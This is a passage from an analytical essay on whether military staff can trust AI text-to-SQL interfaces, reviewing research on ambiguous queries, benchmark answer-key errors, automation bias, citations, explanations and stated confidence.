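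Finally, some answers aren't worth the delay of checking. The head of US Air Force Special Operations Command said that AI had cut the time to get threat intelligence to aircrews over Iran from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A pilot who turns away from a missile site that isn't there loses little, while one who waits for confirmation may die. Checking matters more before a strike on a building, where an unnecessary delay may do little harm and an error can kill dozens of people. Tests can estimate how often each kind of answer is wrong, but someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it.

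The ICRC's position doesn't depend on the results of such tests. It holds that a person must judge whether an attack is lawful, so someone would still have a duty to weigh the other available information even if a system made fewer errors than any analyst. Supporters of these systems may think this asks too much of busy staff who have a reliable tool.

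## Does the system answer the question that was asked?

The supporters and both groups of critics disagree first about how often the interface runs the query the operator intended. Supporters expect a current model to do this nearly every time. Freestone expects ordinary language to cause errors. The critics who worry about checking think most queries will be right but nobody will notice the wrong ones.

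A query that runs normally but answers a different question is more dangerous than one the database rejects, because the officer can tell that a rejected query failed. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) studies a common kind of silent error, in which a question leaves a choice open and the model makes that choice without telling the user. Software that looks for faulty SQL won't catch this error, because the query is correct for one reading of the question.

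### One question, three counts

Suppose a staff officer asks, "How many active units are near the border?" The database holds these seven hostile units, all fictional:

| Unit | Status | Last moved | Distance from border | In a border district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Active | Today | 8 km | Yes |
| 2 | Active | Today | 30 km | Yes |
| 3 | Active | Two weeks ago | 12 km | Yes |
| 4 | Active | Three weeks ago | 20 km | Yes |
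| 5 | Active | A month ago | 41 km | No |
| 6 | Reserve | Yesterday | 35 km | Yes |
| 7 | Active | Yesterday | 70 km | Yes |

"Active" could refer to the status field, which separates standing units from reserves, or it could mean that the unit has been moving. "Near" could mean within 50 km or in one of the districts along the border. A competent analyst could defend any of these queries:

| Reading | Conditions in the query | Units found | Count |
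|---|---|---|---|
| Active status, within 50 km | `status = 'active' AND border_km <= 50` | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 |
| Moved since yesterday, within 50 km | `last_moved >= yesterday AND border_km <= 50` | 1, 2, 6 | 3 |
| Moved since yesterday, in a border district | `last_moved >= yesterday AND border_district = true` | 1, 2, 6, 7 | 4 |

The first query gives the highest count, five, but leaves out Unit 6, a reserve unit that moved yesterday. An officer worried about an attack may want to know about that unit most, and the reply "five" doesn't indicate that it exists. A fourth reading, which counts units with active status in a border district, also gives five but includes Unit 7 instead of Unit 5. Two analysts could therefore agree on the number while counting different sets of units.

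Real databases can produce much wider gaps. Xu and colleagues cite a test question about how many bank accounts in North Bohemia had made a transaction with a particular bank. The official answer is 2,260, because the query counts an account again for every matching transaction. Counting each account once gives 55. A military database could inflate a count the same way if four sensors reported the same battery and the query counted reports instead of batteries.

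Even a simple question can leave many such choices open. *Spider2 Under the Microscope*, an analysis by the AI company Emergence AI, counted 10 to 12 points of ambiguity in the average question of a demanding test set, and listed "active" and "recent" among the vague words. That count includes trivial matters such as column names. Still, ten choices with two options each allow 1,024 different queries, although many would return the same result.

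### Scores for two military prototypes

Johnson and Nam present their Marine Corps logistics system as a way for non-technical users to query data, but their abstract gives no accuracy score. Their work is evidence that such a system can run on modest hardware, but not that its answers are right.

Molek and colleagues did publish scores for their interface to the sensor range in New Mexico. They tried four small models on seven questions, such as how many sensors tower 8 has. One question asked about tower 22, which doesn't exist. The best model, Llama 3.1, gave the right final answer to six of the seven. With the ten rewordings of each question included, it got only 44 of 77 right. They also counted the queries that ran but had the wrong meaning:

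| Model | Right answers out of 77 | Valid queries with the wrong meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 44 | 4 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 34 | 6 |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 26 | 27 |
| DeepSeek Coder (6.7 billion) | 24 | 20 |

Gemma 2 gave wrong answers with no sign of error about as often as it gave right ones, while most of Llama 3.1's failures were of other kinds, such as rejected queries and empty results. An armed force choosing a model should therefore ask for the silent-error rate as well as the accuracy. The scores are out of date, because these models were small even when Molek and colleagues tested them, and current ones would do much better on such easy questions. The comparison may also favour Llama 3.1, because it wrote the rewordings.

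### How a benchmark marks a query

Most evidence about stronger models comes from public benchmarks. A benchmark supplies a database, questions in English and, for each question, a reference query that its creators consider correct. Software runs the model's query and the reference query on the same data and marks the model's query correct if the results match. Researchers call the share of matches execution accuracy. This method accepts correct queries that are written in unusual ways, but it also accepts wrong queries whose results match by luck. For example, the two readings that both count five units would match if the question asked only for a number. A query that follows a valid reading the benchmark's creators didn't choose is marked wrong if its result differs.

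*A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* describes BIRD, one of the two benchmarks that researchers use most. BIRD has 12,751 questions with their queries, on 95 databases from more than 37 fields, including healthcare and hockey. The databases retain the inconsistent formats of the original data, and many questions come with a hint that explains a term or code. Data engineers and database students scored 93 per cent. The best system in July 2024 scored 72 per cent, and by 2026 the leader had reached about 82. Google Cloud reported 76 per cent in a category for single trained models without elaborate software around them.

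The Spider 2.0 benchmark uses company databases that often have more than 1,000 columns, and some of its answers need over 100 lines of SQL. Lei and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Spider 2.0*, where their agent, using OpenAI's o1-preview, solved 21 per cent of the tasks, compared with 91 per cent on the original Spider. By May 2026, the top entry for the main version, Spider 2.0-Snow, had reached 90 per cent on the leaderboard on XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* site.

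The leading entries are purpose-built agents that explore the database before answering. General models do less well without that support. Interfaze's *Spider-2.0-Lite* reports scores of 51 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 47 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash on a related version with a different mix of databases, in a comparison where the company ranked its own model first. If the surrounding software matters this much, an outsider can't judge Maven's accuracy from knowing which model it uses.

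### Errors in the answer keys

Benchmark authors also write wrong queries. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, used an AI agent to flag suspicious questions and had SQL experts check what it found. They found errors in 263 of 498 questions (53 per cent) in a smaller official version of BIRD. For Spider 2.0-Snow, they checked the 121 questions with published queries and found errors in 76 (63 per cent). The most common cause in both benchmarks was that the people who wrote the answers had misunderstood the data or the database's layout. In BIRD, about 30 per cent of the faulty questions were ambiguous.

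One of the Spider 2.0 errors would be very serious in a military system. The question asked for the weather within 5 km of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf. The query in the answer key reversed the coordinates, so it searched north-western Ukraine instead, and it ran without an error message.

To find out how much such errors matter, Jin and Zhu checked 100 randomly chosen BIRD questions, corrected the 48 that needed it, and retested 16 systems. CHESS's score rose from 62 to 81 per cent, which moved it from seventh place to joint first, while another system fell from second to eleventh. A headquarters that bought the top system in the old ranking could have passed over a better one.

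These errors also make the 90 per cent on Spider 2.0-Snow harder to interpret. An agent that answered every question correctly should lose marks wherever the key is wrong. Some errors may not change the result, and XLANG Lab revised the benchmark's queries in October 2025, after Jin and Zhu had taken their copy. But XLANG Lab has also published the expected results for every question so that developers can test their systems, which lets them adjust a system to match the key, including its errors. The rise from 21 to 90 per cent is too large for these effects alone to explain, but it doesn't mean that a system would answer nine in ten questions correctly on a new database.

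Changing data can also make a correct query look wrong. Emergence AI examined 32 of its own answers on Spider 2.0-Snow that didn't match the answer key. It blamed only four on faulty queries and 20 on data that had changed since the key was written. The company has an interest in blaming the benchmark, but the problem is real, and it would be worse in a military database that changes by the minute. A fair military test would have to run on a frozen copy of the database.

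Xu and colleagues separated the difficulty of writing SQL from that of understanding the question. They gave four models 100 questions from the BIRD benchmark, first as originally worded and then with an exact description of the official query's calculation and output. The models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The models answered 49 to 74 per cent of the questions correctly from the original wording and 96 to 100 per cent with the exact description. These models can therefore write almost any query in the set when told exactly what to calculate and return.

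This supports Freestone's claim that language is now the limiting factor, but misunderstanding does not explain the whole gap. In many failures the model returned a name where the answer key had an identity number, or included an extra column, differences that would matter little to an officer. Other answers were marked wrong because the key accepted only one reading of an ambiguous question. On 79 BIRD questions where two readings were valid and gave different answers, the models scored 25 per cent by the official key and 57 per cent when Xu and colleagues accepted both readings.

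### Asking, guessing and declining

A model that notices a question is ambiguous can ask what the user meant, and one that finds the data missing can decline to answer. *ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) measured how often ten models did either in conversations with simulated users about databases from BIRD and the original Spider. Each ambiguous question came from two simulated users who meant different things by it, so a model that guessed could normally satisfy only one of them. The table gives average results for the BIRD databases.

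| Conditions | Ambiguous questions answered as the user meant |
|---|---|
| The model had to answer at once | 20% |
| It could ask, and judged for itself whether the question was ambiguous | 54% |
| It could ask, and the researchers told it what was ambiguous about the question | 65% |
| It had the user's meaning from the start | 72% |

The model was given the type of ambiguity in every row except the second, which is the closest to real use. Even the last figure understates what the models can do, because human experts judged only 83 per cent of a sample of answer-key queries correct.

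Most of the loss came from the models not asking for clarification. They mistook about half of the ambiguous questions for clear ones, and then asked for clarification in only 15 per cent of those conversations. When the researchers told them what kind of ambiguity was present, they asked in 80 per cent. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-Flash were among the best at recognising ambiguity, but when they missed it they were the least likely to ask, doing so in 3 per cent and under 1 per cent of conversations respectively. When a system doesn't ask for clarification, an operator can't assume that the question was clear.

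Asking a second model wouldn't help much. On questions where at least five models leaned towards one reading, 94 per cent of them leaned the same way. Agreement between models, like the votes among candidate answers in the patent example, may only show that they share a default.

The models did better with questions that the database couldn't answer, such as a request to list administrative staff from records of only students, teachers and courses. On the BIRD databases, they gave an acceptable explanation of what was missing for 82 per cent of these questions. For the rest, they wrote a query anyway or gave an explanation that the graders rejected. The graders were language models and may have been slightly lenient.

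Xu and colleagues made the task easier by telling the models to mention any important assumption and to supply queries for other supported readings. They wrote 204 sets of requests, each with one version that left a choice open and two that settled it in opposite ways. One request was for the average rental price per day of a group of films. If two films each cost $6, one for two days and one for six, averaging the daily prices gives $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average number of days gives $1.50. All four models averaged the daily prices. Two mentioned the choice, and only Sonnet 5.5 gave both answers.

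Across the 204 sets, the models usually wrote the right query when the request made clear which reading was meant. When a request was ambiguous, they often answered only one of its two readings, though they could have worked out both. Among the sets where a model got both clear versions right, Sonnet 5.5 returned both readings for 58 per cent of the ambiguous requests, GPT-6 Sol for 48 per cent, Haiku 4.5 for 31 per cent and GPT-6 Luna for 15 per cent. The models were especially poor at noticing ties. If an operator asked for the closest unit and two were equally close, a model would probably return one of them without mentioning the tie.

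According to Xu and colleagues, Snowflake's Cortex Analyst rejects questions it classes as ambiguous, while Databricks' Genie asks a clarifying question if it has been set up to do so. When these commercial products do answer, they use one interpretation of the question and state it.

### Showing the operator the query

Current models are good at writing the kind of paraphrase that LADDER printed for each query. In Xu and colleagues' tests, when a model stated its interpretation, the statement matched its SQL in 99 to 100 per cent of responses. But an accurate restatement can be as vague as the question. "I counted active units near the border" is true of all three queries in the example. A useful restatement would have to be more specific, such as "I counted units whose status field is 'active' and which are within 50 km of the border."

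People may not catch the mistake, even when they know SQL. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, gave 20 professionals and graduate students who knew SQL 12 BIRD tasks each. Half wrote SQL by hand. The others typed questions into a commercial interface running GPT-4o, which showed them its query and let them edit it. The interface group was 31 per cent faster but got 46 per cent of the answers right, compared with 64 per cent for the other group. Most of the interface group's wrong answers came from queries that ran and gave plausible results. Positive remarks during a task did not reliably predict a correct answer in either group.

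With so few people, the difference in accuracy could be chance (p = 0.08), and it shrinks to 14 points if we exclude one session in which the interface kept timing out. The two groups also produced about the same number of right answers per hour. Since a newer model would write fewer bad queries, the scores don't apply to today's systems. But people who could read the query, and had it in front of them, still submitted many wrong answers, and that result is more likely to hold for newer systems.

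Better displays may help, but two studies disagree. Ipeirotis and Zheng describe an experiment with SQLucid, which explains a query in ordinary words, highlights the matching parts of the SQL and lets the user edit it. The 30 participants reached 85 per cent accuracy with SQLucid, against 67 and 56 per cent with two earlier tools, and the gap between novices and experts narrowed. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) compared a step-by-step explanation, a diagram and a dialogue with editing the generated query directly, and found no significant difference overall in accuracy or time. Non-experts did find the step-by-step version more useful. The test queries in this second study contained harder errors, which probably explains part of the disagreement.

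People with little training can also get help from a second model. In Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026), *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, 16 participants, half of them with less than a year of SQL experience, repaired faulty queries that an AI system might have written. They finished 5 of 16 tasks with only a search engine and 32 of 43 when they also had ChatGPT. But they knew from the start that each query was wrong, and an officer whose query contains a silent error wouldn't know that. They also had up to 20 minutes for each query, far longer than most staff would spend.

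None of these experiments settles how well an officer who has never seen SQL would do. The 2026 test of *PleaSQLarify*, a tool that helps people clarify a question step by step, included only people with some knowledge of SQL. Ipeirotis and Zheng call checking by untrained users an open question. The most encouraging result comes from NaLIR, a 2014 system that explained how it had understood a difficult question and offered other readings to choose from. People with little knowledge of SQL completed 88 of 98 tasks with it, compared with 56 with a filter-based search interface.

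Software can show the operator the answer to each reading of a request, rather than a list of the readings. Xu and colleagues had a model first decide whether a request left a choice open, then answer each reading separately and show the answers together. For the border question, the officer might see "five units with active status, or three that have moved since yesterday". Someone who didn't know that "active" had two meanings in the database would learn it from the reply. Compared with giving a single answer, this method raised the share of open requests for which every reading was returned by 63 percentage points, and it answered clear requests just as accurately. It also took about 40 fewer user messages per 100 requests than asking for clarification, although the user was simulated and always recognised the right reading. Each test request left only one choice open, and a real question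 with ten would be harder.

### What military databases add

Models may have seen BIRD and Spider during training, since both are public, but they are unlikely to have seen a classified schema. That alone need not make them inaccurate. Xu and colleagues wrote new questions for their 204 sets, and the four models got 80 to 98 per cent of the clearly worded ones right, though the databases were public and well documented. An armed force could give a model similar documentation for a classified database.

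That documentation has to be correct. BIRD's description of a school database labels one column "unuseful", but Jin and Zhu found that the column separates schools from school districts, so queries that ignore it can mix the two. A military database may have a similar code that separates a battalion from its headquarters. Abbreviations add to the risk because the same letters can mean different things to different services, as when "CP" can be a command post or a checkpoint.

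Missing fields are probably the hardest problem for an operator to spot. If a database records when somebody last reported a unit but not when the unit last moved, the correct response is that the database doesn't show which units have moved. The model may instead use the report date and label every recently sighted unit active. Blank entries cause similar trouble. Among BIRD questions that didn't specify how to treat missing values, about one answer in ten changed depending on how they were treated.

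Engineers can settle some choices in advance by defining each important term once, so that "active" means "moved in the past 48 hours" unless the operator says otherwise. Several commercial data products already do this. The approach suits armed forces, which have long experience of agreeing on definitions, but it covers only the choices that somebody foresaw. It can also mislead an officer who uses a term differently, unless the reply includes the definition.

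A conclusive test would need several hundred questions from operators' logs and a frozen copy of the database they were using. The officers who asked the questions would write down what they had meant before seeing any answer. Two specialists would then independently write the correct query for each question, so that their disagreements showed how ambiguous the questions were. The interface and a third specialist would answer the questions as originally worded, and graders would count silent errors separately from visible failures, clarifying questions and refusals. With 400 questions and 20 silent errors, the true silent-error rate would probably lie between 3 and 8 per cent, which is precise enough to compare with the specialist's.

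The same material could test the display. Officers without SQL training would see right and wrong answers and mark the ones they didn't believe. Some answers would show only the reply, some a full restatement and some the rival counts. If the interface made no more silent errors than the specialist, the supporters would be right about querying. If it made more, but the officers caught most of them from the restatement without rejecting many good answers, the remedy would be a better display. Freestone's case would be strongest if the errors persisted after the model had asked its questions and the officers had read the restatement.

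## Can operators tell a right answer from a wrong one?

Even when an interface runs the right query, the records may be out of date or the summary may misreport them, so operators still have to decide which answers to believe. They can make two kinds of error, either of which can be fatal. Automation bias leads people to accept a machine's output without enough checking, while algorithm aversion leads them to reject output they had good reason to follow. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) recount in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that faults in the Patriot missile system's automatic tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people in 2003, when organisational practice favoured the automatic settings. The crew of the USS *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake when they disregarded their own ship's data.

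### Identifying aircraft with a machine's advice

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person looked at ten pictures of aircraft with some features hidden, and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser sometimes as a human analyst and sometimes as an AI.

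People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch answers on an AI's advice. Their estimated chance of switching was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. But their main measure counts every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, so a low rate may reflect stubbornness as well as good judgement. There were also few people at the top of the scale, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

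In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice alone, the estimates are 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI.

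Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 45 per cent figure is probably inflated, because the trials seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's initial answer. The 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, and about 44 per cent of rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 520 trials, close to the paper's total of 516. "Following" advice meant switching to match it, so a cadet who was right from the start and kept the same answer would count as having rejected the AI. By the same rule, a case in which the AI confirmed a cadet's mistake would not count as automation bias.

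The evidence that the two groups differed in following wrong advice is stronger, though training may not explain the difference. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets had volunteered in return for a little course credit. The cadets had also scored 77 per cent in the practice rounds, against 52 per cent for the civilians. The experiment also couldn't test errors of omission, where people fail to notice something because the machine didn't report it. This is the error to worry about when an operator reads a summary that leaves out an enemy battery.

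### How many errors get through

Calibrated trust means, in part, relying on a system as much as its actual reliability warrants. Suppose an interface is right 90 per cent of the time and its users accept 99 per cent of its answers. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong, but the users reject only ten. Even if all ten are wrong, the users still accept 90 wrong answers. The table compares this case with others.

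| What users reject out of 1,000 answers | Errors that get through | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10, all of them wrong | 90 | 0 |
| 10, picked at random | 99 | 9 |
| 100, picked at random | 90 | 90 |
| 100, all of them wrong | 0 | 0 |

If a system gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, users who reject 100 answers at random match their acceptance rate to its reliability, but on average they accept 90 wrong answers and reject 90 correct ones. Telling staff that the system is wrong one time in ten therefore does little by itself, because they also need a way to tell which answers are wrong.

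Researchers call the first ability calibration and the second discrimination. An officer who rates every answer as 90 per cent likely to be right is perfectly calibrated for this system but can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Many trust studies measure only how much people trust a system, so they don't measure discrimination.

### What models know and what users think they know

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured both abilities with 301 American adults. In the first part, 122 of them read a model's answers to academic or trivia questions, each with the explanation the model normally gave, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see.

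They scored discrimination by pairing every right answer with every wrong one:

discrimination = pairs in which the right answer got the higher confidence ÷ all pairs

Guessing scores 0.5, and perfectly separating right answers from wrong ones scores 1. The three models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but people reading the models' explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. The explanations therefore did not convey useful information the models had about which answers were doubtful. Readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

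In the second part, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations for another 179 people. The explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some were around a hundred words long, some were about 25 or 30, and the rest gave only the answer and the statement of certainty. People had more confidence in the longer explanations but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference too small to be meaningful. An interface that writes a full, well-argued paragraph may therefore persuade an officer without giving the officer any better grounds for judging the answer.

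The wording about certainty was more helpful. In cases where it happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's calibration and discrimination both improved, but their own answers didn't become more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people who overrode the model were right 33 per cent of the time, on questions where the model was right 39 per cent of the time. A warning is most useful to an officer who can then look at the image or call the unit.

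The study used GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old, and the researchers chose questions that these models often got wrong. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but the study gives no reason to expect that people are any better at spotting the mistakes that remain.

### Source citations

An operator can check an answer that comes with links to its sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people do so. They asked 308 American adults eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, and showed them an AI's response to each. Half the responses were wrong, and the researchers varied whether the responses included an explanation, links to sources, or both. The table gives the share of people who agreed with the AI.

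| The response contained | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answer | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| An explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a trial run got wrong. Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by ten points, but adding an explanation cancelled most of that reduction. Sources also made people more confident in their final answers, even when the AI was wrong.

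The links would probably have helped more if more people had used them, but 189 of the 308 never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened at least one source reached the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who opened none. Most answers were therefore wrong even when people opened a source, although all the links led to real and relevant pages. The comparison may also overstate how much the links helped, because people who open sources may be more careful in general.

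*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that attached relevant or random citations to a commercial chatbot's answers. Citations raised people's trust even when they were random, but trust was lower among participants who checked them. Citations therefore help only the people who open them to verify an answer, and they reassure everyone else whether or not they support it.

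These studies used general knowledge. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a database interface. It showed 90 people whose work involved data analysis ten statements about visitors to an online shop, four of which were wrong. One of the four gave a figure for visitors aged 45 to 70 that the software had calculated for visitors of all ages because a filter was missing. A staff officer would face the same kind of error if a query about hostile units left out the condition that the units be hostile.

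A third of the participants saw only the statements. Another third also saw the program code and its output, and the last third saw the calculation steps in a plain visual form, linked to the relevant figure. All participants rated each statement from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate).

| Shown with the statement | Average rating of right statements | Average rating of wrong statements |
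|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Code and output | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Linked steps, with errors marked in red | 2.8 | −2.2 |

The display had already marked each error in red when people used the linked steps, so the strong result there shows that people believe a correct warning. It does not show how they would do with errors the software had missed. The ratings for code are better evidence of detection, because nothing in the code pointed to the error. That group became much more doubtful about the wrong statements, even though more than half were beginners at programming or had never done any. But they ended up undecided on average, and one participant thought the facts mostly matched the code. This fits the earlier finding that people who can see a faulty query often accept it anyway.

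### Explanations and evidence

Explanations have the weakest record of the three aids. In Kim and colleagues' study, an explanation raised agreement with the AI by 11 points when it was right and by about five when it was wrong. It also made people much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question (28 per cent with an explanation against 71 per cent without one, when the answer was right). An officer satisfied by an explanation may therefore not ask the question that would have exposed a mistake.

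Other results are slightly more favourable. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that natural-language explanations raised people's acceptance of right advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent, with no measurable fall in how often they overrode wrong advice. This is a benefit if the advice is usually right. But the paper warns against taking it as evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad, and the increase could come simply from greater trust.

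Showing people the evidence seems to work better than telling them what to conclude from it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked factual claims with different kinds of help from an AI assistant, on cases where the assistant's confidence was low. When the assistant was right, raters who saw only the evidence it had gathered were correct 79 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent without help. When it was wrong, they did no worse with the evidence (64 per cent) than without help (62 per cent). Some other kinds of help led raters to rely too much on the assistant, and their losses when it was wrong cancelled out their gains when it was right.

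*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a similar pattern among participants, who tended to report relying less on the AI if they used the underlying evidence in their decisions and more if they used its explanations. This is only a correlation, and sceptical people may simply be more inclined to look at evidence. A military interface could show either a paragraph explaining why three batteries seem to be preparing an attack or the three reports behind that conclusion. The experiments favour showing the reports, at least for finding errors.

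Explanations help people spot wrong answers when they contradict themselves. In Kim and colleagues' study, the AI wrongly answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which would put about half the continent's people in Brazil. When wrong answers came with explanations, people agreed with 83 per cent of the answers if the explanation was consistent and 70 per cent if it was inconsistent. Such contradictions will probably become rarer as models get better at writing consistent prose, and the remaining errors will be harder to spot.

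Professionals can use such clues. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion for analysts in a security operations centre, who investigate alerts about possible attacks on a computer network. The companion drafted a verdict for each alert. For seven alerts, it called the activity malicious but the analyst closed the case as harmless. Six of these disagreements were judgement calls, but one was a clear mistake by the companion. It reported that a piece of malware described in the alert's background documentation had been found on the computer, even though it also wrote in the same draft that there were no matching events on that machine.

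The analyst caught this error, which is encouraging because these were trained people doing their own jobs. But a list of disagreements includes only the errors that somebody noticed. In all seven disagreements, the analyst overruled an alarm, so none shows an analyst catching an attack that the companion had called harmless. A missed attack is the error that would do the most damage in a headquarters too.

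### Stated confidence

Steyvers and colleagues' result makes a good case for having the interface state how confident the model is in each answer. Of the three aids, this is the only one that can help operators tell right answers from wrong ones without opening a link or reading a report. But the improvement depends on how well the stated confidence tracks whether the answers are right. If the interface displays "I am sure" with a wrong answer, people will be more likely to believe it.

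Warning people that an AI is badly calibrated doesn't fully solve this. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) describes experiments in which the AI reported too much or too little confidence. With some support, most participants could recognise the mismatch, and they then trusted its predictions less in both cases. Lower trust makes sense when an AI is overconfident, but an underconfident AI is more accurate than its stated confidence suggests.

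People also respond to statements about how well developers have tested a system. In the aircraft experiment, the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it. Cadets switched almost twice as often for the tested adviser, while civilians of similar age hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. Listening to test results is a good habit, but the label in this experiment had no connection with whether the advice was right, so it couldn't help anyone find an error. For real systems, the usefulness of such a label depends on the quality of the testing.

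### How often models guess

A model can also help by declining to answer when it doesn't know, but models differ in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests this with factual questions in more than 40 subjects. Its "hallucination rate" looks only at the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and is the share of those it answered wrongly instead of declining.

Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. The first guesses on 60 per cent of the other 400, so it gives 240 wrong answers and declines 160 questions. The second guesses on only 5 per cent of them, so it gives 20 wrong answers and declines 380. An operator using the second model has far fewer wrong answers to detect, and the people in Steyvers and colleagues' study could barely tell wrong answers from right ones themselves.

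A model can have a low guessing rate without knowing much. In a 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate at 1 per cent, and the next lowest was 12 per cent. A model that declines every question is useless to a staff that needs to know where the enemy is, so a buyer has to look at both accuracy and guessing. Accuracy has improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. By the autumn of 2026, the most accurate model answered about two thirds of the questions correctly.

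These rates measure what models recall from training, whereas an interface like Maven is supposed to fetch its facts from records, so the rates shouldn't be read as error rates for military queries. They are more relevant when the records don't contain the answer, because a model that tends to guess may fill the gap from memory or inference. The Pentagon's applications can run on different suppliers' models, so two officers with similar chat windows may be relying on models that differ in how readily they guess.

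### How intelligence analysts express doubt

American intelligence agencies have had common standards for this problem since 2007. The current version is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, from the office that oversees the agencies. When analysts express how likely something is, they must choose from a fixed list of terms:

| Term | Alternative term | Chance |
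|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive separates likelihood, which concerns the event, from confidence, which concerns the basis for the judgement, including the amount and quality of information. Someone can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads, because the reasoning is sound even though the outcome is uncertain. An analyst could write, "Battery 15 is likely to move again tonight", followed by, "We have low confidence in this judgement because it depends on one radio intercept." The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, to keep readers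 from confusing them.

Operators can't use a figure such as "95 per cent confident" in a chat window until they know whether it refers to the translation of their question, the quality of the records or the situation on the ground. The figure might cover only whether the model has read the database row correctly, while the row itself comes from one doubtful intercept. Steyvers and colleagues measured a different quantity, the model's internal confidence, which is the probability it gives to its own answer.

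Analysts must also describe the quality of their sources, including their age and the possibility of deception, and separate information from assumptions and judgements. The sample reply about Batteries 12, 15 and 31 would fall short of that standard because it left out the sources. The directive is the obvious model for an interface that answers a logistics officer, though it may not bind one, because it applies to the agencies' analytic products and doesn't discuss chatbots.

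Human analysts often fall short of it too. The National Intelligence University (2024) wrote that the agencies had struggled to apply the directive because it never defined the confidence levels. A practitioner who had worked on thousands of assessments recalled in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework, and that analysts preferred plain words such as "likely" without the numbers. Plain words do carry some common meaning. In an older CIA survey, analysts most often took "probably" to mean a 75 per cent chance and policymakers a 70 per cent chance, and both groups put "unlikely" at 20 per cent.

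An instruction in the prompt would be enough to make a language model use the seven terms, but getting it to use them accurately is harder. If the interface calls 200 answers "very likely" in a month, between 160 and 190 of them should turn out to be right. A unit that kept its logs could check this and tell its officers how often that particular system's "very likely" answers are right.

### From the laboratory to a headquarters

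Most of the people in these experiments were civilians answering questions that didn't matter to them. The results are still relevant because the researchers knew which answers were right and mostly assigned the aids at random, which is rarely possible during a real operation. When random citations raise trust, or an extra hundred words raises confidence without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones, the cause is probably a general reading habit that soldiers share. The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over.

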